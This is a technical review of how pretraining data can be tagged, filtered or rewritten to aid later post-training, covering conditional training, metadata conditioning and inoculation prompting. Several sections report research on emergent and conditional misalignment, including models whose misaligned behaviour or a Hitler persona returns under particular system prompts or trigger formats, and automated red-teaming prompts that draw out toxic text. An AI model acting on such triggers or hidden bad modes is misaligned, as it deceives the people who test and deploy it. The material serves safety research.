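# Designing pretraining data for the post-training that will follow

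## Pretraining, post-training and the choices open to a corpus designer

A large language model takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in two broad steps. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, the corpus, which comes mostly from the web. During post-training, developers train the resulting base model further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests.

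Developers have mostly chosen the pretraining corpus for capability and left behaviour to post-training. A designer who knows which post-training methods will follow can instead select, label, rewrite or add text so that those methods work better. Some proposals for doing this are intuitive, such as training on text labelled by a reward model (a model that scores text by how desirable it is). Others, such as deliberately keeping toxic text in the corpus, are less intuitive.

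### The stages and their sizes

Pretraining minimises the loss, which is the average over the corpus of −log p(x_N | x_0, …, x_{N−1}), where x_N is the token that came next. The loss is low when the model gives those tokens high probability. The formula treats helpful and harmful passages alike, so the model learns to continue both. Recent corpora contain trillions of tokens. For example, DeepSeek trained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion.

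Many developers now add a stage called midtraining before post-training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define it as an intermediate phase on more specialised data, still mixed with general text, that is shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset). For example, the Japanese project described in *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) pretrained on 6.3 trillion tokens and then on 4.2 trillion with more mathematics and code. Midtraining then used 0.8 trillion tokens to improve question answering and 0.4 trillion to increase how much text the model can take in at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000.

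Post-training is far smaller than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) collects the counts for two open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for its own experimental models, which have 6.9 billion parameters.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens, with long-context training | Post-training tokens | Post-training share |
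|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion | 0.7% |
| Models of Tice and colleagues | 500 billion | 50 billion | about 4 billion, plus 270,000 preference pairs | 0.7% |

The amount depends on the kind of assistant. For a later model in the Olmo family, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 47.6 billion tokens of fine-tuning for a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 3.4 billion for a version that answers directly. Token counts also understate the effort. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Post-training took about nine of those days, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings.

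### The methods that follow pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the pretraining loss to example prompts paired with the desired answers. The developer minimises the average of −log p(answer | prompt), usually computing the loss only on the answer's tokens.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of answers. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, it minimises

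−log σ( β [ log p(y₊ | x)/p₀(y₊ | x) − log p(y₋ | x)/p₀(y₋ | x) ] )

Here p₀ is the model before this stage, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to p₀. The method raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a reward model trained on human or AI judgements, or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. RL can't reward an answer the model never produces, so it depends heavily on what the base model can already do. Developers often use the three methods in sequence. Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and RL in that order. DeepSeek instead used SFT and RL to train separate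 specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to match them all.

Two further methods change the model's behavior while it is generating text, without changing its weights. Activation steering adds a chosen direction, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Researchers often find this direction by subtracting the average activations on text without some trait from those on text with it. The method is not especially strong. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, AxBench, in which steering vectors did poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning.

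Tag-aware decoding uses tags, which are short strings in the training text that describe it, for instance as harmful. In one version, SafeBeam, the decoder keeps several candidate continuations and drops those after which the model gives the harmfulness tag a high probability. Unlike the other methods, this one requires a model that saw the tag in training.

### What a designer can do to a document, and when

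The simplest choice is to remove a document, but the designer then has to decide what to replace it with. Tice and colleagues wanted a corpus without discussion of AI, so they used a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. They replaced the flagged documents by repeating some of the others, so 500 billion tokens of training contained 453.5 billion distinct ones. Keeping a dubious document can be the right choice if a later method works better on a model that recognises such material.

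Rewriting and tagging lie between those two. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes one rewriting step that keeps the factual content of a harmful passage but adds context presenting it as risky, and another that turns the worst passages into dialogues in which the assistant refuses a request. Tagging leaves the text unchanged and adds a description. Each tag needs its own token or string, which is easier to arrange in advance. The LLM-jp-4 developers, for example, reserved 344 empty vocabulary slots for control tokens they might want later. A designer who tags for toxicity and later needs to control something else has to restart the whole training pipeline, a risk that Castillo and colleagues call pre-committing.

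Finally, the designer can add new text, which today is usually written by another model. The amount can be small; in experiments by Tice and colleagues, the added documents made up about 1% of the corpus.

Each of these can start at the first token, after a delay, or only in midtraining. Starting early applies the intervention to more text, but fixing a mistake then means repeating the full pretraining run, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours for the 6.9-billion-parameter models above. Repeating midtraining takes less compute. The best amount of data also depends on when it is introduced. Liu, Neubig and Xiong varied when code entered the training of small models (at most one billion parameters) and what share of the data it made up. High shares worked when the code came early, but lower shares worked better when it came late, and a larger share could not make up for a late start.

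### Why the stages might need joint design

One training stage can make the next less effective. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that very long SFT can reduce what a model later gains from RL, an effect that others had documented and that they saw in their own training at NVIDIA. They therefore moved much of the learning into midtraining, on up to 500 billion tokens, and kept SFT short.

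They also found that base-model scores did not predict results after post-training well enough to choose between recipes, so they gave every candidate the same SFT and compared the outcomes. Tice and colleagues found a case where post-training reversed the ranking of two corpora. Adding documents about misbehaving AI systems made their base model choose the misaligned action in 51% of test scenarios, against 45% for the ordinary corpus. After identical post-training, the model with the added documents misbehaved less, so choosing a corpus from the base models' scores alone would have meant picking the worse one, at least by this test.

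The best time to start safety interventions can also depend on the decoding method. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, models were safest under ordinary decoding when interventions on harmful text began in the middle of pretraining, but safest under SafeBeam when the interventions began at the start.

A more general argument for joint design is that the effects of post-training may not last. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the distribution they learned in pretraining. They treat training as data compression. A model of limited size compressing a large dataset D₁ (pretraining) and a small one D₂ (alignment) does best overall by favouring the large one. Under their theorem, fine-tuning on a small third dataset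 worsens compression of D₂ faster than compression of D₁, by a factor of order k = |D₁|/|D₂|. With Olmo 3's token counts, k would be around 130.

Their experiments cover two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving away from the pretrained state is harder than moving back. They saved three successive checkpoints during SFT and collected each one's answers to fresh prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forwards) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models. On one instruction dataset with Llama2-7B, the losses were 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. Several other gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two losses also come from different target texts, so the difference may be partly because the earlier checkpoints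 wrote more predictable answers.

The second prediction, rebound, is that a more deeply aligned model loses its alignment faster when fine-tuned in the opposite direction. The team fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired trait, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired trait scored higher at first, dropped faster and ended lower. The initial drop became steeper as model size increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and as pretraining data increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

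This suggests, but does not prove, that models return to their pretraining distribution in particular. The second round of data directly opposed the trait, so the trait would have declined somewhat anyway. The evidence for a pull from pretraining is the shape of the curve, which falls quickly and then flattens. Ji and colleagues state that they have not tested elasticity systematically over the whole course of pretraining and alignment, and that the theorem rests on an assumption about how probability is spread over the data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea to single training examples, and attributes most of the reversion to those on which the aligned model's predictions differ most from the fine-tuning targets. If elasticity is even roughly right, corpus designers have good reason to care about it, because the corpus determines what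 a model falls back to.

Most developers cannot act on that reason directly. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* that many start from a released model whose pretraining data they cannot obtain or change. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) calls pretraining "a fixed sunk cost" and for that reason varies the corpus only in a small synthetic setting. The option left to these developers is to continue pretraining on their own text. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes doing this with released Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on roughly 105 to 198 million tokens, which is within reach of a small laboratory. Whether so little text can replace a corpus built for the purpose is a separate question.

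### Alignability and how to measure it

Alignability is how close a given post-training method can bring a base model to the desired behaviour, at a given loss of capability. It depends on both the model and the method, so a corpus might make a model easy to steer without improving the results of DPO.

Researchers usually measure three things. The first is behaviour after post-training, for example the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests the model complies with. The second is lost capability, normally measured as a drop on standard benchmarks. Tice and colleagues reported an average drop of at most 4 percentage points across seven benchmarks. The third is persistence, or how much of the behaviour survives further fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on harmless data (benign fine-tuning).

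The measures can disagree. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text about a world of invented drugs and effects. The harmful text named a drug that would cause a given injury. All the models refused direct harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, so the corpora looked equally good on that measure. When only the harmful text had been removed from the corpus, benign fine-tuning brought the attack success rate to 43.2%. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome kept the rate near zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

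Vergara-Browne and colleagues formally define a related concept. They call a model adaptable to a task, for a size b and a score δ, if some program of at most b bits with access to the model's weights scores at least δ on the task. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Their definition covers how small a program can be and still produce a behaviour, but not how much the change harms performance on other tasks or how long it lasts.

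### Why a tag could help

Castillo and colleagues give a simple account of how tags might improve alignability. Suppose the corpus mixes text from several sources f, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Without tags, the model has to infer the source from the context, and its prediction is a weighted average over the possibilities:

p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

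Whoever writes the context controls the last factor, p(f | context). The same average gives the chance that a whole continuation is toxic. Suppose toxic sources yield toxic text half the time and clean sources 1% of the time. If the context makes a toxic source 5% likely, the chance of toxic output is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 3.45%. A hostile context that raises the 5% to 60% raises the chance of toxic output to 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.01, or 30.4%. If the developer supplies a tag that fixes the source as clean, p(f | context) drops out and the chance is 1% with either context.

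That 1% is an idealisation, because it assumes that the model follows the tag whatever the context. The model's prediction, p(next token | context, f), also depends on the context, so a hostile passage can still affect it. An ordinary tagged corpus does little to prevent this, since clean tags almost always accompany clean text and the model rarely trains on examples where the tag and the text conflict.

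## Pretraining on text labelled good or bad by a reward model

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that started this line of work. They automatically scored each sentence of a corpus, pretrained small models on the scored text in five ways, and compared the results with ordinary pretraining. They wanted to keep undesirable text in the corpus, because removing it can make a model less capable, but they also wanted the model to be unlikely to produce such text in use.

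The "human preferences" of the title were scores from automatic tools, one for each of three tasks. The classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. A detector counted pieces of personal information, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, per character. For Python code, a checker counted violations of PEP8, the standard style guide, per character. The reward R is the negative of the score, so cleaner text has a higher reward.

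### Five training objectives

Write a document x as a series of segments x¹, …, xⁿ, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. Ordinary pretraining maximises log p(x) for every document. Filtering does so only for documents whose average reward is above a threshold t:

L_filter(x) = log p(x) if the mean of R(x¹), …, R(xⁿ) is above t, and 0 otherwise

In practice this means discarding the low-scoring documents and repeating the others until the model has trained on the planned number of tokens.

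Conditional training keeps every document and puts a tag cⁱ before each segment:

L_cond(x) = log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ), where cⁱ is "good" if R(xⁱ) ≥ t and "bad" otherwise

If the second of three sentences in a forum post is an insult, the model trains on the post with a bad tag before the insult and a good tag before each of the other sentences. Earlier work had tagged whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that tagging segments worked much better. They left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved capability and barely worsened the scores.

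The chosen toxicity threshold was 0.00056. This must be a probability of toxicity, since the rewards are never positive. The threshold is so strict that many sentences tagged bad were probably harmless by ordinary standards, so the good tag marks unusually clean text.

To generate text, the developer starts the model with the good tag. For toxicity and personal information, the decoder blocks both tags by setting their probability to zero, so that the model can't switch to writing bad text halfway through. For code, the decoder blocks only the bad tag, so the model can still write a good tag before each new line. The developer deletes these tags afterwards.

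The other three objectives change how strongly the model learns from each segment:

- Unlikelihood training raises the probability of segments above the threshold, as usual, but lowers the probability of each token in the segments below it. For those tokens it maximises α log(1 − p(token)), where α sets the strength.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), so that the model learns more from better text. A small β makes the difference larger.
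- Advantage-weighted regression replaces R in that weight with R − V, where V is the model's own estimate of the reward. Text therefore counts for more when it is better than expected.

### What the labels changed

Every model had 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The text came from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English documents, or from Python files on GitHub. Korbak and colleagues then sampled 4,096 passages from each model without a prompt and scored them with the same tools that had labelled the training text.

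The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction. The score was still falling when training ended. Using the same classifier for labelling and testing somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because a model can learn the classifier's mistakes along with its correct judgements.

The team measured broad capability by taking passages written by GPT-3 and calculating how much less probability each small model assigned to them than GPT-3 did (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For the Python task, they used a code model in place of GPT-3. Conditional training gave the best combination of capability and cleanliness on the toxicity task. On the other two tasks, no alternative labelling method beat it on both measures at once. Filtering produced better-styled Python, but it reduced capability more than any other method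 on both Python and personal information.

The team also fine-tuned the prose models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and averaged the scores.

| Pretraining objective | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
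| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training reduced performance only slightly here. It did worse on HumanEval, a test of writing working programs. When the models had 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem, only filtering matched ordinary pretraining.

The ranking of methods also changed under attack. Korbak and colleagues had another model, InstructGPT, write prompts likely to draw out bad text, and fed the most successful ones back as examples for ten rounds. The most effective toxicity prompts they list had an average score of 0.96 against the ordinary model, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood training. Unlikelihood training was easily the most robust method on this task, but the least robust on personal information.

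Conditional training did well against the average attack prompt but less well against the strongest ones. For personal information, the best listed prompt scored 0.058 against the tagged model and 0.036 against the ordinary one. That prompt was a row of similar email addresses, which the tagged model continued despite the good tag. Scores for all five methods were still rising after ten rounds.

### Labels throughout or only at the end

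To compare labelled pretraining with feedback added later, Korbak and colleagues switched ordinary models to the labelled objectives 50% and 90% of the way through pretraining, for the remaining tokens. The late runs used the same text in the same order, so the main difference was how much of it was labelled.

The paper variously gives the shorter run's token count as 300 million, 330 million and, in one place, 3.3 billion. The last must be a slip, since 10% of 3.32 billion is 332 million. The longer run had 1.66 billion tokens.

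| When the labels were used | Labelled tokens | Personal-information score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last 50% | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last 10% | about 0.33 billion | 0.0023 |

Late labelling therefore led to scores 1.4 and 1.8 times as high as labelling throughout, a smaller gap than the "two to three times" reported for the shorter run. The model with labels throughout also took ten rounds of attacks to reach the score that a late-labelled model had after one. There was also a clear gap in toxicity.

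Some of the gap may come from introducing the tags late. An existing model's vocabulary has no entries for them, and after the team added them, both capability and cleanliness dropped for roughly the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter run. Reserving the tokens before pretraining, as the LLM-jp-4 developers did, would avoid part of this drop but would not teach the model what the tags mean.

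A more important limit is that the late stage was supervised. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but left out those runs because they were not competitive with supervised training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that labelled pretraining beats the reinforcement learning that developers now use. The late stage also reused ordinary web text, whereas modern post-training uses examples written or selected for the purpose. But the late stage was very large by post-training standards, since even the shorter run used 10% of the token budget, compared with well under 1% for the assistants in the previous section. The result is good evidence that more labelled text helps when the text and the method stay the same.

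### Writing the toxicity score into the text

At about the same time, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea on larger models at NVIDIA in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They cut the corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. Their first method, MEDA, puts a rounded score, such as "toxicity: 0.1", before the text. Their second, INST, puts an instruction or description there instead, such as "This is a non-toxic post."

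INST labelled only samples with high or low toxicity scores. Samples scoring at least 0.5 counted as toxic and made up 4.14% of the corpus, while those scoring below 0.1 counted as clean. INST labelled 90% of each group and left about 65% of the corpus unchanged, so its models saw far more unlabelled text than those of Korbak and colleagues.

The team tested the models on about 100,000 prompts and drew 25 short continuations for each. Toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic, was 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary models. The table shows how much each method reduced this probability in the runs with 150 million samples. In the filtered corpus, clean samples replaced the toxic ones.

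| Model size | Filtering | INST, no label in the prompt | INST, clean label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 16.0% | 5.4% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 16.5% | 9.2% | 63.5% |
| 8.3 billion | 19.6% | 13.4% | 69.5% |

With the clean label, INST did far better than filtering, and its advantage was largest in the largest model. Without the label, it did worse than filtering at every model size. Nearly all of the benefit depends on including the label when the model generates text.

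Performance on standard benchmarks barely changed. The paper also compares INST with a published post-training method that fine-tunes a model on non-toxic text generated by a language model. At 357 million parameters, that method reduced toxicity probability by 38%, compared with 60% for INST. The comparison is only approximate, because the two figures come from separate studies with different baselines and Perspective API changes over time.

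Labelling text with exact scores such as 0.67 reduced toxicity probability by only 7%, compared with 36% for MEDA's two rounded values. Labelling fewer samples also weakened the effect, though less for the larger model. When INST labelled clean text amounting to 3.8% of the corpus instead of 31%, the reduction fell from 59.7% to 27.4% at 357 million parameters, and from 63.5% to 51.4% at 1.3 billion.

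### Tags in larger models

Google used a version of the method in PaLM 2, one of the largest language models of 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, its developers added control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data and had good results for toxicity. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open three-trillion-token corpus, also reviews how other developers prepared their data. It notes that PaLM 2's developers used Perspective API to find toxic text, but did not give enough detail about the control tokens for others to reproduce the method.

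Later work has used the same format for other labels. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes tagging documents by quality, in five tiers from low to high, during continued training on Dolmino, a dataset made for midtraining. The benchmark average was 46.8 without a tag, 46.6 with the "low" tag and 53.1 with "medium-high". The top tier was best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but "medium-high" was best overall, so a developer has to test which tag to use.

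Later sections cover other projects that used harmfulness tags in models of 1.7 billion parameters or used a document's web address as the tag, as well as the larger control vocabulary used by Castillo and colleagues.

### The undesirable mode remains available

A model trained this way has learned to write bad text when given the bad label. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that putting their toxic label before a prompt would make the model generate toxic text. Filtering doesn't teach the model such a label, although a filtered model may still be able to write toxic text.

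The forum post *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* argues for accepting this. ("P(doom)" is slang for one's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe.) Its author proposes tagging deceit, criminality and other traits throughout the corpus, then blocking those tags when the model is in use. The probability the model assigns to a blocked tag would also warn that the text was heading toward that trait. The author adds that text people have already written is easier to classify than a capable model's output, because those people had no reason to adapt to the classifier.

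Commenters replied that a software bug or anyone with leaked weights could turn the bad mode on. Blocking a tag works only while the developer controls the decoder. The author agreed that publishing the weights of a model with a criminality tag would be unwise, and suggested first training a second model to copy the original with that mode permanently off.

Another commenter pointed out that a model barred from "bad" text might be unable to warn anyone about a danger. In reply, the author proposed tagging lies as deceit, but not truthful reports that somebody lied. A classifier like Detoxify scores each sentence by itself, so it is poorly suited to making that distinction and may well tag an insult quoted in a news story as bad.

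### Inoculation prompting and conditional misalignment

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, label bad behaviour in fine-tuning data instead of removing it. Their label is an instruction to show the unwanted trait, which they add to the training examples and leave out when they use the model. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. Without the label, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish examples carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model reliably answered in French.

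Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If the prompt already accounts for the Spanish, training pushes the model less towards speaking Spanish everywhere. The instruction therefore has to describe the trait, and a similar sentence that didn't mention it had no such effect.

The technique also works against emergent misalignment, a more serious problem in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault starts to misbehave generally. For example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also give dangerous advice on other subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three datasets.

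Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that the bad behaviour can return in contexts that resemble the training data. They repeated the insecure-code experiment with the "evil assistant" instruction. The resulting models behaved well with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but gave misaligned answers under some other system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained with secure code.

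In another experiment, the team added 90 examples that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual answer format, to about 3,000 ordinary ones. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The team then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them answered "Hitler" at most 1% of the time without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% with it. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back at a substantial rate. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and the persona returned only for wording very close to it, so how easily the persona returns depends heavily on the label.

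These were fine-tuning experiments with English sentences as labels. A special token is easier to filter out, because a developer can remove it from anything a user types but can't list every sentence that resembles an inoculation prompt. But filtering out the token doesn't protect against ordinary text that the model associates with the bad mode, as the row of email addresses showed.

Bad behaviour can also return in some contexts when the training data has no labels. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, without an inoculation prompt. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of standard test questions. The rate rose to 25.0% when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, because the code format had become an accidental tag. A deliberate tag at least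 gives the developer a known condition to test.

Inoculation still usually removes most of the bad behaviour in ordinary use, and some forms of training reduce what remains. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, then tested it with the exact inoculation prompt used in training. The misalignment rate was 21.6% when another model had written the training answers and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written its own. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included written-out reasoning. The paper also cites results from Anthropic, where inoculation during reinforcement learning for production models reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in tests without the inoculation prompt, as in ordinary use.

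### When later data carry no tags

Ordinary post-training examples have no good or bad tag, so the model goes back to averaging over clean and toxic text. The weak results for INST without a label in the prompt show how much of the benefit this can lose. Korbak and colleagues also tag almost every sentence in pretraining, which makes untagged dialogue unlike nearly all of the pretraining text.

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, gives an account of how the stages could instead build on each other. After the good tag, a well-trained model approximates

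p(x | good) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x)

which is the original distribution of text, weighted by how likely each passage is to get the good label. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the starting model p₀ aims for a distribution proportional to p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where r is the new reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is the one with the good tag, the result is proportional to

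p(x) · p(good | x) · exp(r(x)/β)

The new reward is then added to the effect of the old label. Korbak compares alignment methods to layers of a cake, each starting from the result of the previous one. The formula holds only if the good tag is in the context during reinforcement learning. Without it, p₀ is the untagged average and the formula loses the factor p(good | x).

A designer who plans ordinary post-training could therefore put the good tag at the start of every post-training example and every conversation once the model is in use. But if every post-training example is clean and carries the same tag, the new data doesn't teach the model the difference between good and bad text, and the model may gradually stop responding to the tag. Mixing in some pretraining text tagged good and some tagged bad should help prevent this. Neither Korbak and colleagues nor Prabhumoye and colleagues trained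 their models into assistants, so their results don't show how quickly the tag would lose its effect.

Untagged post-training may also leave the bad mode largely intact. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers fell to about 0.1% on the standard questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. The later training clearly worked in both contexts, but less well in the one that resembled the insecure code. A bad tag used in pretraining would label far more text than a short fine-tuning run contains, so a developer should test the model with that tag both before and after post-training.

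The bad tag could be useful in post-training. Tan and colleagues taught a model to associate the name "Alice" with capital letters and "Bob" with Spanish. An inoculation prompt that relied on one of these associations worked only after the model had learned it. By the same logic, a developer could use a tag whose meaning the model learned in pretraining to label flawed examples that are hard to remove from later data. The developer would have to include the tag in the corpus from an early stage and keep blocking it when the model is in use.

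## Prepending source and quality metadata to documents

Developers usually delete a web page's address before training. Metadata conditioning instead puts the address in front of the document, sometimes with other facts such as topic or quality, so that the model can use this information when predicting the text. The address already comes with the page, whereas labeling text as good or bad first requires a classifier.

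In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on documents that began with "control codes". A code could name the website a document came from, its subject, a date or a task. There were around 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). To get a favourable review, for example, a user would enter the code "Reviews" with a high rating.

CTRL was meant to give users control over the output. Most later work has focused more on efficiency, or how much training a model needs to reach a given score. Control and efficiency need separate evidence, because some metadata speed up training without making the model much easier to steer, and other metadata help with steering but don't speed up training much.

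### Training with addresses, then without them

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, introduced the best-known recent method, MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown). It has two phases:

1. For the first 90% of training, every document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model reads this line but learns to predict only the document, so the loss is the average of −log p(document | address).
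2. For the last 10%, the documents have no addresses and the loss is the ordinary −log p(document). The learning rate continues on its planned schedule.

The second phase lets the model work normally without an address. Gao and colleagues also trained a model with addresses throughout, then tested it without them. Its average score on ten benchmarks was 50.3, compared with 55.7 after ordinary pretraining. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the score fell from 42.7 to 28.8.

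Mixing in 10% plain documents throughout training also avoided this problem and averaged 56.4, but putting them at the end gave 56.7. Ending training with 20% plain documents did about as well (56.8), and ending with 30% did slightly worse (56.2).

### How much training MeCo saves

Gao and colleagues compared MeCo with ordinary pretraining at four model sizes. MeCo's final phase, which uses documents without metadata, lasted 16 billion tokens for the three smaller models. For the largest, it lasted 10 billion tokens, or 12.5% of training, because of when the team had saved its checkpoints.

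| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary pretraining | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

The often-quoted saving of 33% comes from the 1.6-billion-parameter model. MeCo reached a score of 56.7 with 160 billion tokens (1,536 GPU-hours), while ordinary pretraining took 240 billion (2,304 GPU-hours) to reach the same score. The team did not measure the saving at other model sizes. MeCo also raised scores when two other corpora were used for pretraining, by 1.1 points with C4 and 0.8 with RefinedWeb.

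These gains are small, and the team trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last 10% of an ordinary run with three different sets of data, and the average score varied by only about 0.1 points. Complete runs would probably have varied more, since these three shared the first 90% of their training. The 0.2-point improvement in the smallest model could easily be due to chance. The improvements in the larger models are more convincing, mostly because they recur across sizes and corpora.

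MeCo also did better than stricter data selection. The 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 56.0 when trained on only the best 70% of a larger pool of text, as judged by a classifier. The same classifier had already filtered that pool once, so a second pass may have had little left to improve.

### Which metadata speed up training

The meaning of an address does not matter for efficiency. Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, so that every Wikipedia page began with the same meaningless characters, and the average was still 56.7. The benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together. Keeping only the ending of each address, such as "org", put documents into much larger groups and lowered the average to 56.2.

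Short topic descriptions such as "technology leader biography", written by another language model, worked almost as well as addresses, scoring 56.6. But writing them took about 1,500 GPU-hours, nearly as much as training the model.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) tested several kinds of metadata on models of 1.5 billion parameters. The models trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with 10% of the documents left without metadata throughout. One model trained with full web addresses, another with a rounded score for educational quality, and a third with a topic and a format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article", each drawn from 24 categories.

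Of the metadata tested, only URLs helped. A model trained with URLs prepended to its documents needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary pretraining on 100 billion. Adding quality scores to the URLs eliminated this gain.

The benefit was also larger when the prompt included solved examples. With five examples before the question, the address model averaged 47.8 and the ordinary model 46.7. With none, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7.

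Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi could not reproduce MeCo's improvement. Their version scored 46.7 with five examples in the prompt, the same as ordinary pretraining, and 46.2 with no examples. They suggest that differences in data, models and evaluation software may explain the discrepancy. The evidence for prepending URLs in general is stronger than the evidence for MeCo's schedule.

In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) asked whether the other labels had failed because they were too coarse. The earlier quality label had only three possible values, because FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages with a rounded score of 3, 4 or 5. The new label was a two-digit score, roughly from 25 to 50. For topic and format, a language model wrote free-form descriptions instead of choosing from fixed lists.

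They also tried appending metadata to the end of each document. The model then has to predict the metadata from the text, and this prediction counts in the loss. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks after 100 billion tokens. Ordinary pretraining scored 46.7.

| Metadata | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
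| Quality, two-digit score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 | 46.7 |
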